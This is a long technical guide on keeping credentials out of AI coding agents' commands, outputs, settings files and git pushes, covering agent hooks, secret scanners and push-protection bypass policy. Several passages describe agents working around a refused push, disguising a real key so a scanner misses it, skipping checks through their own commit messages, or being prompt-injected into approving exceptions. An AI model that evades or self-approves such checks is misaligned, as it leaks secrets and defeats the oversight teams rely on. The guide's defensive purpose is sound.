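Pre-commit hooks and push protection check only text that goes into git. Most shell commands and their output never enter git, although both can contain keys. To check them, a scanner has to connect to the agent's own software through an agent hook.

### How an agent hook checks a command

Suppose the shop's agent wants to test its connection to Stripe. The model writes a command, and Claude Code runs it. Before doing so, Claude Code starts any script that the user has registered for its `PreToolUse` event and gives the script a description of the command, shortened here:

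```json
{
  "hook_event_name": "PreToolUse",
  "tool_name": "Bash",
  "tool_input": {
    "command": "curl -H 'Authorization: Bearer sk_live_…' https://api.stripe.com/v1/balance"
  }
}
```

The script passes the command to a scanner and reports the result through its exit code, the number a program returns when it finishes. A minimal version with Gitleaks looks like this:

```sh
#!/bin/sh
jq -r '.tool_input.command' | gitleaks stdin -v --redact --exit-code 2 >&2
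```

Here `jq` extracts the command from the JSON. If the script returns 0, Claude Code carries on as usual. If it returns 2, Claude Code refuses the command and shows the model the script's error message. Claude Code treats most other codes as a fault in the hook and runs the command anyway. Gitleaks normally returns 1 when it finds a secret, so without `--exit-code 2` this hook would detect the key and still let the command run. The command also runs unchecked if Gitleaks is missing from the machine. You can quickly test the hook by asking the agent to `echo` a fake key.

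Cursor works in much the same way. Its event is called `beforeShellExecution`, and the script can return `allow`, `deny` or `ask`, where `ask` passes the decision to the user. Cursor also runs the command by default if the hook crashes.

GitGuardian's ready-made hooks for both agents use its scanner, ggshield, which sends the text it scans to GitGuardian's servers. The hooks therefore need a network connection, and a second company receives the agent's commands.

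A hook registered only for shell commands doesn't check the agent's other tools. Microsoft (2026) found that Claude Code's GitHub Action could remove credentials from the environment of shell commands, but its file-reading tool could still open `/proc/self/environ`, where Linux lists the same variables. Anthropic has since blocked that route, but a team should still register its hook for file reads and MCP calls. Prompts need a check as well, because developers sometimes paste in a failing API call that contains the key (Sonar, *Your secrets are leaking to AI coding agents*).

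Hooks also can't check what the agent's software sends on its own. Sonar cites a researcher who found xAI's Grok Build agent uploading developers' entire repositories to cloud storage, including a planted API key and database password from a `.env` file.

### Four commands, before and after they run

The table shows four commands the shop's agent might run while looking for a payment fault. The Stripe key is in an environment variable, a named value that the operating system passes to a program when it starts.

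| Command | What a scan before the command can find | What the output contains |
|---|---|---|
| `curl -H "Authorization: Bearer sk_live_…" https://api.stripe.com/v1/balance` | The whole key | The account balance |
| `curl -H "Authorization: Bearer $STRIPE_SECRET_KEY" https://api.stripe.com/v1/balance` | Only the variable's name | The account balance, plus the key if a debugging option is on |
| `env` | Nothing | Every environment variable and its value |
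| `ps -ef` | Nothing | The command line of every running program, including any keys |

A scanner can find a key before a command runs only if the key is typed in full in the command. The model must already have had the key to write that command, so refusing to run it doesn't undo the exposure. Refusing does keep the key out of the list of running programs and, as explained below, out of a settings file.

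Using the variable is better but not completely safe. The shell replaces `$STRIPE_SECRET_KEY` with the key before it starts `curl`, so the key is part of the running program's command line. If the agent runs `ps -ef` in another window while `curl` is running, the key appears in the output. The exposure lasts only a second for a balance request, but days for a server started this way. Running a program that reads the variable itself, such as `node test-payment.js`, is safer because the key never appears on a command line.

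Blocking `env` by name prevents some accidents, but an agent can get the same environment variables from a line of Python or from any program that prints its settings when it crashes, so only scanning the output covers all of these cases.

A command's output is harder to scan than the command itself because it is longer and full of commit identifiers, checksums and colour codes, which cause both false alarms and misses. The scan also comes after the command has taken effect, so it can't stop the command from sending a key to another server.

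### A key in a process listing

Xia and Park (2026), in *SlotGuard*, describe a leak of this kind in an agent's session log. A debugging command used `ps` to print the full command line of a running experiment, which contained this text with a real key in it:

```sh
AZURE_OPENAI_KEY="${AZURE_OPENAI_KEY:-<raw-key>}"
```

If the variable has no value, the shell uses the text after `:-` instead. Someone had put a working key there so that the experiment would run even if the variable was empty. Once `ps` printed the line, the key became part of the conversation and went to the model provider again with each later turn.

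A scanner that looks for a name, an equals sign and a value can miss this key, because the text after the equals sign begins with `${` and another name. A scanner that relies on providers' key formats can also miss it if the key has no distinctive prefix. Xia and Park therefore wrote rules for shell fallbacks, and for command-line options and web addresses that contain credentials.

SlotGuard is a program that runs on the developer's machine between the agent and the model provider. It replaces each secret it detects with a made-up value in the same format and records the pair in a table for that session. The model works with the made-up value. If the model later writes a command that needs the secret, SlotGuard puts the real value back just before the command runs.

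Xia and Park tested SlotGuard on 200 artificial sessions containing 852 planted credentials. Simpler replacement methods leaked 23.5% of the credentials, because the model provider could still piece together keys that were split up or embedded in other text. SlotGuard leaked none because it also tracks related values from one turn to the next.

The 23.5% is weak evidence of how often such leaks happen in real work. It represents 200 of the 852 credentials, and the simpler methods leaked something in all 200 sessions, so exactly one credential leaked per session, probably because every test session contained one difficult case. SlotGuard's perfect score covers only the kinds of leak its makers thought to plant, and Xia and Park say that it can miss sensitive values.

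They also measured how much hiding information hurts the agent's work, using 200 tasks and four models.

| What the model received | Tasks completed, lowest to highest of the four models |
|---|---|
| The original text | 93.5–100% |
| SlotGuard's substitutes | 89.5–100% |
| Placeholders that name the type of value | 20.5–38.5% |
| Generic labels | 2.5% with every model |

Replacing a credential with a label such as `API_KEY` can lead a model to treat the credential as missing or to write a command that no longer works, so hooks that replace secrets with `[REDACTED]` call for care. But the test also hid file paths, which agents need for almost everything they do, so masking only the secrets would probably disrupt their work much less.

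Realistic substitute keys can cause false positives. If the agent copies one into a configuration file and the real key doesn't replace it, a commit scanner may block the commit.

SlotGuard can also run in a model gateway, a program that passes all requests on to the model provider. For a team choosing where to scan, this may be the most useful part of the design, because SlotGuard can change the text there even if the agent's hooks can't withhold output. Checking a turn takes about 14 millionths of a second without an optional language model that looks for sensitive names, so speed is not an obstacle.

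### Programs that print their own credentials

A key can appear in the agent's output even if the agent never runs `env` or `ps`. The agent may run a program somebody else wrote, in which a forgotten debugging line prints the key.

Chen and colleagues measured how often agent skills leak credentials. They randomly sampled 17,022 of the 170,226 skills on one marketplace, searched them for signs of credential handling, and ran the suspicious ones in a sandbox with fake credentials. Three reviewers then classified the results and confirmed leaks in 520 skills, of which 83 were malicious and 437 leaked credentials through carelessness.

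The careless skills had 1,371 faults. Of these, 1,007 (73.5%) were lines that printed credentials, and the printed credentials reach the model with the rest of the output.

The 73.5% is a share of the faults, not of the skills. The 437 careless skills are 2.6% of the sample, so at most 2.6% of the sampled skills can have printed a credential by mistake. This fits the finding in *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* that such leaks are rare.

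Scanning the command would not have helped with any of them. If the shop's agent runs `python skills/refund/run.py`, the hook receives only the script's path. Scanning the script for keys wouldn't help either, because a line like `print(api_key)` contains only a variable name, and the key first appears in the output. But before installing a skill, a team can search it for print and logging calls that use names such as `token` or `secret`, which is roughly how Chen and colleagues found their candidates.

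### How an approved command becomes a file

Shell commands can also end up in git. When Claude Code asks for permission to run a command, the user can choose "Yes, and don't ask again". Claude Code then saves a rule in `.claude/settings.local.json`, inside the project folder. The shop's file might look like this:

```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "allow": [
      "Bash(npm run:*)",
      "Bash(PGPASSWORD=winterboots24 psql -h db.shop.example -c 'select 1')"
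    ]
  }
}
```

The `npm run` rule is a pattern that covers many commands. The other rule is one complete command, including the database password.

In November 2026 the security company Apiiro reported how often these files reach public GitHub repositories. It searched GitHub from 1 to 3 November and found 2,539 distinct secrets in 1,994 repositories. IT Post's *「次から聞かないで」で鍵まで保存。Claude Codeの設定ファイルから秘密情報2,539件、Apiiroが公表* (2026) describes the research in detail.

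| Where the secrets were | Files searched | Secrets found |
|---|---|---|
| Current copies of `settings.local.json` | 104,185 | 1,379, in 1,122 files |
| Older versions of that file in git history | not given | 734 more |
| Shared settings, agent transcripts and similar files | 76,011 shared settings files, of which 298 held secrets | 426 more, by subtraction |

News reports sometimes confuse the number of files with the number of secrets. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) gives 1,122 as the number of secrets in the local files, but that is the number of files. The total of 2,539 secrets also includes those from transcripts, where secrets can end up without anyone choosing "don't ask again".

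About 1.1% of the current local settings files contained a secret, but the share depends heavily on how long someone has been approving commands. *Claude Code speichert Passwörter in Freigaben* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that one in ten files over 8 KB held a secret, compared with fewer than one in 500 files under 500 bytes.

Apiiro didn't test any of the credentials. It counted 1,379 values as real because 636 matched a provider's key format and the other 743 were passwords or tokens next to the address of a public server. One company it notified confirmed that its key still worked. Many others may still work too, since 379 of the secrets were database passwords, which issuers can't revoke automatically. In half of the repositories, the file had been public for at least 217 days.

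Apiiro compared 16 coding agents, and Claude Code was the only one it confirmed to save complete approved commands in a project file by default. Apiiro saw the same behaviour with the newer models Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, so using a better model doesn't prevent this.

### Why git doesn't always ignore the file

Claude Code tries to keep the local settings file out of git. The first time it writes the file in a repository, it adds the file to the user's global ignore list, which applies to every repository on that computer. But it doesn't change the project's own `.gitignore`, so someone who copies the folder to a computer without that entry can commit the file by accident. The same can happen if the folder becomes a repository only after Claude Code has written the file. And if git already tracks the file, ignore rules don't affect it, so each new approval can go into the next commit.

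Apiiro traced 1,105 of the repositories and found that in 539 of them, a commit with Claude as co-author had changed the file. It concluded that Claude itself often commits the file. That is plausible, since an agent that commits every changed file would include this one, but the co-author line doesn't prove it. According to Cornelißen, Claude Code's commit instructions warn the model about `.env` and `credentials.json` but don't mention Claude Code's own settings file.

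Slashdot's *Claude Code's 'Don't Ask Again' File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026) quotes a reply in which Boris Cherny, Anthropic's head of Claude Code, wrote that the program had not removed secrets from the "Don't Ask Again" file in the past and that the team was looking into ways to prevent the leaks. But he argued that users must have created and committed the exposed files by hand, because Claude Code adds the file to the ignore list when creating it.

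Cherny's explanation doesn't cover folders that became repositories later. TechSpot's *Claude Code's "don't ask again" button is leaking passwords and API keys* (2026) also describes earlier bug reports that conflict with his explanation, in which Claude Code sometimes failed to add the file to the ignore list. A user had reported the saved secrets in August 2025, and a bot closed that report in January after 60 days without activity.

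Cherny recommended auto mode, the classifier-based default, which should reduce saved commands because users approve far fewer. However, auto mode still asks about some sensitive commands, and a reader pointed out that those approvals can be saved in the same way, which Cherny called a "good catch". Anthropic plans to try a basic secret scan in Claude Code and a way for auto mode to detect the problem, but it has not given a date.

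An agent hook can already prevent some of these leaks. Claude Code runs `PreToolUse` hooks before it asks the user for permission, so if a hook refuses a command, the user never gets the chance to save it in a settings file. This works only if the scanner recognises the secret.

### What scanners miss in saved commands

Apiiro ran Gitleaks and TruffleHog on the 1,122 files. Gitleaks flagged 564 of them (50%) and TruffleHog flagged 643 (57%). Together they flagged 907 (81%) and missed 215. Only 300 files set off both scanners, which is a good argument for using two. True coverage may be lower, because a scanner can flag a file for one secret and miss another, and because Apiiro selected the test files with its own search.

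The secrets that scanners miss are mostly passwords inside ordinary commands, after `PGPASSWORD=`, `sshpass -p` or `mysql -p`. Gitleaks' generic rule can capture the value after `PGPASSWORD=` because the name contains "password", but its entropy filter then discards a password such as `winterboots24`. A password after `sshpass -p` has no such name for the rule to match.

The commands themselves are distinctive, though, so a team can write a rule for them:

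```toml
[extend]
useDefault = true

[[rules]]
id = "password-in-command"
keywords = ["PGPASSWORD", "sshpass"]
regex = '''(?:PGPASSWORD=|sshpass\s+-p\s*)["'\\]*(?:\$\{\w+:-)?([^\s"'\\$}]{4,})'''
secretGroup = 1
```

The `[extend]` lines keep Gitleaks' built-in rules, which a custom configuration would otherwise replace. The expression ignores variables such as `$DB_PASSWORD` but catches a password typed as a fallback after `:-`, like the key in the process listing. It has no entropy limit, so it will report sample passwords in documentation. It cuts off a password at a dollar sign or closing brace, which matters if someone uses the result to search for other copies. The shop can use the same configuration in its agent and commit hooks.

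### Other files that collect keys

A file that git ignores can still be published in a software package. *Your AI coding assistant just shipped your API keys*, from the security company Lakera, examines Claude Code's local settings files in npm packages. Lakera scanned about 46,500 packages and found the file in 428, according to TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026). In 30 of those packages, the file contained live credentials.

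That is about one settings file in 13, compared with roughly one in 93 on GitHub, though the two companies used different criteria. One likely reason these files get published is that npm doesn't read the developer's global ignore list when it builds a package. It uses the project's `.gitignore`, or its `.npmignore` if there is one. The command `npm pack --dry-run` lists what a package will contain before anyone publishes it.

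Configuration files for MCP servers are a larger source. GitGuardian found 24,008 secrets in them in 2025, more than nine times Apiiro's total, but only 9% still worked. That share may differ for Apiiro's secrets, which are a different mix of credentials.

Keys for MCP servers are easier to keep out of git than keys in saved commands. Claude Code lets users write `${STRIPE_SECRET_KEY}` in a project's `.mcp.json` and fills in the value when it starts the server. It also accepts a fallback value after `:-`, which should never be a real key.

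Instruction files such as `CLAUDE.md` and `AGENTS.md` describe a project's conventions for an agent. Radware's *The New .env* reports live keys in these files too, for example in notes on how to fix an "API key invalid" error. The agent reads the file at the start of every session, so a key there goes to the model provider each time, even if the task doesn't involve the key.

### What to scan, exclude and keep out of commands

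Other agents' folders need the same attention as Claude Code's. ironPeak's *Leaking secrets from the claud* (February 2026) warned about secrets building up in `.cursor/` and `.continue/` as well as `.claude/`. The table gives a set-up for the shop, which uses Claude Code.

| Text or file | When to scan it | What to do in git |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts, commands and file reads | Before the agent uses them | Nothing, unless the agent saves them |
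| Command output | Before it reaches the model, if the agent or a gateway allows this; otherwise straight afterwards | Keep saved logs out |
| `.claude/settings.local.json` | After interactive sessions and before unattended runs | Exclude it in the project's `.gitignore` |
| `.claude/settings.json` and `.mcp.json` | At every commit | Keep them, with variable names in place of keys |
| `CLAUDE.md` and other instruction files | At every commit | Keep them, without keys |
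| Saved transcripts and agents' memory files | Regularly, on the developer's machine | Exclude them |
| Packages and container images | Before publishing | List the files to include, so that nothing else gets in |

A commit hook never checks the ignored files, so the shop has to scan the folder directly with `gitleaks dir .claude`. Two commands show whether the local settings file is in git now or has been before:

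```sh
git ls-files .claude/
git log --all --oneline -- .claude/settings.local.json
```

If either command lists the settings file or a commit that changed it, the shop should replace every credential the file has ever held. It can then add the file to `.gitignore` and run `git rm --cached .claude/settings.local.json`, which removes the file from future commits but leaves it on the machine.

The shared settings file needs to be protected from changes as well as scanned for secrets, because it can define the hooks. Check Point Research's *RCE and API token exfiltration through Claude Code project files* points out that anyone who can commit to the repository can edit this file. The shop should therefore keep its scanning hook in settings that an administrator controls, outside the project folder.

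To keep passwords out of command text, a team can give the agent small scripts for common jobs. For example, a script called `check-db` could fetch the database password from a central store and pass it to `psql` in an environment variable. The agent would then run `./check-db`, and if a developer chose "don't ask again", the saved rule would contain only the script's name. The script shouldn't print the password or write it to a log.

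Cornelißen also recommends approving patterns, such as `Bash(npm run:*)`, rather than complete commands. This keeps passwords out of the settings file but gives the agent more freedom. A rule like `Bash(psql:*)` would let the agent delete the customer table without asking, whereas a rule for `./check-db` allows only what the script does.

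## What happens to an autonomous run when a scanner blocks it

When a scanner blocks an agent's push, the agent has to repair its commits, ask for an exception or stop. Repairing them is harder than it looks because the agent has to change commits it has already made.

### Why deleting the key doesn't clear the block

Say the shop's agent worked without a commit hook and made three commits before its first push:

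```
a1f03c2  Move payment settings to config/payments.json   (adds the Stripe key)
b27d9e4  Add payment tests
c3e81b0  Update the setup notes
```

An agent pushes three commits, the first of which added a key, and GitHub blocks the push. The agent deletes the key from the file, commits the deletion and pushes again. GitHub blocks this push too because, although the fourth commit doesn't contain the key, the push still includes the three earlier ones. Each git commit is a snapshot of the whole project, so the key is in all three, even though only the first one added it.

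When push protection blocks a key, the agent has to remove it from every unpushed commit that contains it, according to GitHub's *Working with push protection from the command line*. If only the latest commit has the key, `git commit --amend --all` replaces that commit with a corrected one. For an older commit, GitHub recommends an interactive rebase, in which the agent goes back to the earliest commit with the key and removes the key there, and git then rebuilds the later commits on top.

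An interactive rebase opens a text editor, which can leave an unattended agent waiting for input. If none of the branch's commits are on the server yet, the agent can combine them into one instead:

```sh
git reset --soft "$(git merge-base HEAD origin/main)"
# now replace the key in config/payments.json
git add config/payments.json
git commit -m "Fix payment settings"
```

The first command moves the branch back to the point where it left `main` but keeps all the changes ready to commit. The project loses the three separate commits, which rarely matters for a small fix.

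The agent also has to put something in the key's place. Microsoft's *Examine GitHub Push Protection* shows a C# program with its Stripe key replaced by a call that reads an environment variable. In the shop's case, that change alone would bring back the original fault, because the agent wrote the key into the file only after the upgraded program stopped loading `.env`. The agent has to fix the loading, or have the program fetch the key from the shop's secrets store, and then rerun the payment tests. It should also check that the store has an entry for the live site, without printing the value. If that entry is missing, the push will succeed but payments will fail after the merge.

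Before pushing, the agent should scan all the rebuilt commits, for example with `gitleaks git --log-opts="origin/main..HEAD" --redact`. Repairs can add secrets of their own. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) examined 170 silent failures by coding agents, and in 10 of them the agent had written a new secret into the code during the repair. (That is 5.9% of the failures, not of all repairs.)

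### What the error message has to contain

GitHub's error message gives the type of secret and the commit, file and line where it appears. The message shown in GitLab's *Secret push protection* gives the same details and an instruction to remove the secrets. Neither message includes the name of the replacement in the team's secrets store or a warning that removing the secret in a new commit won't unblock the push, though a capable agent can often work these out.

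A team can write a fuller message for a check that it runs itself:

```
BLOCKED: Stripe live secret key (value hidden)
Where:   config/payments.json, line 3
Commits: a1f03c2, b27d9e4, c3e81b0
Shown:   1 of 1 findings
Fix:     read STRIPE_SECRET_KEY from the secrets store
         remove the key from all listed commits, not only the latest
Then:    run the tests, scan the branch, push once more
Stop if: the string is not a secret, or the next push fails too
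```

The count of findings is useful because GitHub shows at most five at a time, so an agent may think it has finished when it hasn't. The commit identifiers help when git is set to push several branches at once, because GitHub may refuse the push over a branch the agent never meant to send. The agent could then search its own changes for a long time without finding anything. The team doesn't control the wording of the code host's refusals, but it can put the same repair instructions in `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md`.

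*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates a repair that relies on this kind of message. The paper's program, FORGE, checks each action of a coding agent before it runs. It allows a push only if a Gitleaks scan and a code security scan have both passed since the last edit, plus a dependency scan if the agent changed the project's dependencies. In the demonstration, FORGE blocked a push because the agent hadn't run the code security scan. Its message listed the missing scan and the tool to call. The agent ran the scan, found a database vulnerability in its own code, rewrote the code, passed both scans and pushed.

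FORGE reads the scanners' output directly, so the agent can't get through by falsely reporting a pass. Scans run before the last edit don't count. But the example is a single run in which the agent repaired a database vulnerability rather than a leaked key.

### When the run should stop

Some blocks have no repair that an agent can safely make alone. A team can set the rules before the run starts:

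| Situation | What the agent should do |
|---|---|
| The key is only in the agent's own unpushed commits, and the secrets store has an entry for it | Repair and push again |
| The store has no entry for the credential | Stop until a person adds one |
| The string doesn't seem to be a secret | Leave it unchanged and ask for an exception |
| The key is in commits that are already on the server | Stop; a person revokes the key and decides whether to rewrite the history |
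| The scanner fails or times out | Retry with a smaller push, then stop |
| A second push fails over the same secret | Stop |

The third row covers false alarms. If the scanner flags a harmless commit identifier, an agent that keeps trying may change the value until the push goes through, which could break the program. If the string is actually a real key, changing how it is written only hides it from the scanner.

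Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a stricter rule that the company uses in its own testing. When a classifier flags a model's attempt to escape its test environment, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Ending the task would be excessive for an ordinary refused push, which the agent can usually fix in a minute or two, but appropriate for an agent that tries to turn off the scanner.

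Stopping can also lose work, because a cloud agent's environment may disappear when the run ends, along with any unpushed commits. If the team saves those commits, the copy still contains the key, so it needs the same protection as the secrets store.

### Bypass and repair rates

GitHub doesn't appear to have published an overall bypass rate for push protection. Organisations can see their own figures, including which secret types and repositories have the most bypasses, and GitHub also breaks down the reasons people give for bypassing.

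There also seems to be no published figure for how often coding agents repair a push that a secret scanner has blocked. GitHub's Copilot agent tries to fix secrets in its own code before it finishes a pull request, but GitHub gives no success rate. The nearest measurement is *SecProbe* (2026), which tested agents on 353 vulnerability-repair tasks. The best combination of model and agent software, GLM-5.3 with Terminus-2, completely repaired 28.33% of them, although partial repairs were common.

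Replacing a key with a variable is much simpler than most of those tasks, so agents probably do better at it. *SecProbe* is still a reason to check that an agent's repair worked. A team can measure how often its own agent succeeds by putting a fake key in the first of three unpushed commits, asking the agent to push, and recording whether the final history is clean, whether the program still works and how many attempts the agent needed.

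### Counting correct and false blocks

A rough calculation shows how often a scanner would block unattended runs. Suppose agents make 10,000 commits of 100 lines each, and the scanner checks every added line. The other inputs come from three studies.

| Input | Value | Source | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit size | 100 lines | Assumed | Larger commits would bring more false alarms |
| Secrets | 13 per 1,000 commits | GitGuardian, Claude Code commits in December 2025 | A year old, and counts only secrets that reached public GitHub |
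| Recall | 88% | Basak and colleagues, Gitleaks | The benchmark comes partly from Gitleaks' own findings |
| False alarms | 0.2 per 1,000 lines | Mishra, Gitleaks | Four Python projects, one of which produced 49 of the 61 findings |

The commits contain a million lines and 130 secrets. The scanner blocks about 114 of the secrets and misses about 16. It also raises 200 false alarms, so nearly two thirds of its blocks are mistaken.

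If each block falls on a different commit, the scanner stops 3.1% of commits. A run of 20 commits then has about a 47% chance of at least one block and about a 33% chance of at least one false block. The shop's agents make 400 commits a month, so they can expect about eight false blocks and fewer than five correct ones each month.

The false-alarm rate is the least certain input. Mishra measured 0.208 for Gitleaks but doesn't present it as a general rate. Excluding Mishra's own project, which has about 39,000 lines of Python and most of the findings, would lower the rate to roughly 0.05. Basak and colleagues measured 46% precision for Gitleaks, which would mean about 134 false blocks alongside the 114 correct ones. The recall and false-alarm figures come from versions of Gitleaks released years apart, so they may not both hold for any one version.

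The table keeps the other inputs the same and varies the false-alarm rate.

| False alarms per 1,000 lines | False blocks in 10,000 commits | Share of blocks that are correct | 20-commit runs with at least one false block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 20 | 85% | 4% |
| 0.05 | 50 | 70% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 200 | 36% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 500 | 19% | 64% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 10% | 88% |

At one false alarm per 1,000 lines, most runs would need a person to step in over something harmless. An agent that meets nine false blocks for every real one also has good reason to assume the next block is false. For overnight runs, a team should aim for a false-alarm rate near the top of the table.

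False alarms cluster in practice, so fewer runs would be falsely blocked than the table suggests. Mishra's scanner, for example, reported six copies of the same sample address, and one narrow exception would have removed all six. Reviewing the findings for a week before blocking anything should remove a good part of the false alarms.

### Block or warn

The case for blocking is strongest when a run is unattended, because only the agent reads a warning, and if it carries on, the key ends up on the server. The case for warning is that a false block can waste a night's work, while a false warning does almost no harm. Warnings also allow broader rules, which find more passwords.

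It makes sense for a team to block pushes that match known key formats or its own prefixes, and to leave noisier rules to the pull request. In the 2023 comparison, GitHub's scanner, which had narrower rules than Gitleaks, had 75% precision and 36% recall. On the same 10,000 commits, those figures would give about 47 correct blocks and 16 false ones.

GitLab has also removed one kind of block that agents couldn't properly fix. Since version 17.11, its push check has scanned only the changes, so an old key elsewhere in an edited file no longer stops a push.

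### When the scanner runs out of time

If a secret scan times out, GitLab and GitHub both let the push through, even though the scan hasn't cleared it. A workflow diagram in GitLab's *Secret Push Protection Monitoring* labels this outcome "accept - scan timeout". GitHub scans the commits after the push.

GitLab accepts a push if the secret scan times out, citing a product principle that teams must always be able to deploy to production. If a scanner fault stopped every push, a company might be unable to release an urgent fix, and some teams would never turn the feature on. A later scan can still find the secret. GitLab logs each push it accepts after a time-out, so a team can see how often this happens.

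Some companies choose to reject a push when the scanner has an error. Pricefx, which sells pricing software, runs Gitleaks on its own GitLab server, where a scanner error can make a push fail. The user then has to open a support case.

When the scanner fails, refusing an unattended agent's push is usually better than allowing it. The agent can easily wait ten minutes and try again, whereas a key that gets through stays in the history and has to be replaced. Urgent repairs normally involve a person, who can be given a separate, logged way to push. The main risk of refusing is that a long scanner failure stops every agent at once, so someone should get an alert after a few failed attempts.

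Time-outs may add little to the number of secrets that get through. If one push in a hundred timed out and secrets were spread evenly across pushes, only one or two of the 130 would go unscanned, compared with the 16 that the scanner misses anyway. The number could be higher, though, because large pushes are the most likely to time out and have the most room for secrets.

### Who may approve an exception

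By default, anyone who can write to a repository can bypass GitHub's push protection by choosing one of three reasons, according to GitHub.

| Reason | What GitHub records |
|---|---|
| "It's used in tests" | An alert that is already closed |
| "It's a false positive" | An alert that is already closed |
| "I'll fix it later" | An open alert |

GitHub also adds each bypass to the audit log and emails the owners, security managers and any administrators who follow the repository. The advice on Microsoft's training page to fix bypassed secrets is sound, but only the third reason leaves an open alert as a reminder. If somebody mislabels a real key with either of the first two reasons, it won't appear among the open alerts.

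Organisations can require approval to bypass a block. Under the rules in GitHub's *Delegated bypass for push protection*, owners, security managers and people on a bypass list can bypass a block themselves, while everyone else has to send a request. An agent that pushes with an owner's account can also bypass blocks, so it needs its own account with fewer permissions.

According to GitHub's *Bypass requests for push protection*, reviewers see who pushed and when, along with the repository, commit and file. The request expires if they don't answer within seven days. Because approval also covers later commits with the same secret, a reviewer should first look at the string in its file and, where possible, test whether it is a live credential.

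An agent with only a command line may be unable to request a bypass when GitHub blocks its push. GitHub returns a web link for the request, but only the account that made the push can open it. The page appears not to exist for anyone else, so the agent's supervisor can't use the link. The simplest workaround is for the agent to stop and report the finding with the secret's value hidden. A person can then take over the branch and push it from their own account.

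A false block at midnight may hold up the run until morning. GitHub shows organisations the average time their reviewers take to respond to bypass requests (*Metrics for push protection bypass requests*, 2024). If that average is six hours, an overnight run that needs an exception would lose most of the night waiting for one.

Letting an agent approve its own exceptions is risky, even though it has read the code and can often recognise a sample key. The agent committed the string and may repeat the same mistake when reviewing it. It also has an incentive to approve the exception, which would help it finish its task. A file or web page it has read may also contain planted instructions to treat a real key as a test value.

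GitHub lets organisations use an app to approve requests automatically. This is reasonable when the app applies fixed rules, such as an exact list of published sample keys, but much riskier when a language model decides. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026), a study of hidden instructions on GitHub, recommends that a model's verdict never be enough on its own to pass a security check, because attackers can influence it. The paper's preferred alternative is a visible signal that only a project's maintainers can set.

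GitLab lets whoever pushes skip the check, either with a push option or with a set phrase in a commit message. An agent writes its own commit messages, so it can skip the check itself. GitLab logs each skip, and a team should treat any skip by an agent's account as an incident and scan those commits at once.

### Keeping the decision outside the agent's control

In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described cases in which Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. A team should therefore expect that an agent will sometimes try to get around a refused push, even if its instructions forbid this. The final check should run where the agent can't change it.

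*Agent Authenticator* argues that if a safeguard runs inside the process it is meant to limit, an attacker's text that takes over the agent can take over the safeguard too. It proposes that a named person approve each high-risk action on a separate device, though nobody has yet built the full design.

Local hooks are still useful for fixing problems early, but they shouldn't be the last check. On the server, the agent's account should have no bypass rights, no exemption from push protection and no permission to change the scanner's settings. Every route to the repository also needs a check. GitHub says push protection covers its MCP server only for public repositories, so a team with private code should test that route with a fake key or not give the agent access to the MCP server.

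The strongest arrangement is to give the agent no credentials for the code host. The shop's agent could commit in a sandbox, and a separate program outside the sandbox could collect the commits, scan them and push them if they pass. Only that program would hold the GitHub token. It could refuse to push whenever the scan failed or timed out, and return a full error message for the agent to work from. The shop would have to maintain another program, and the 16 secrets that the scanner misses would still get through.
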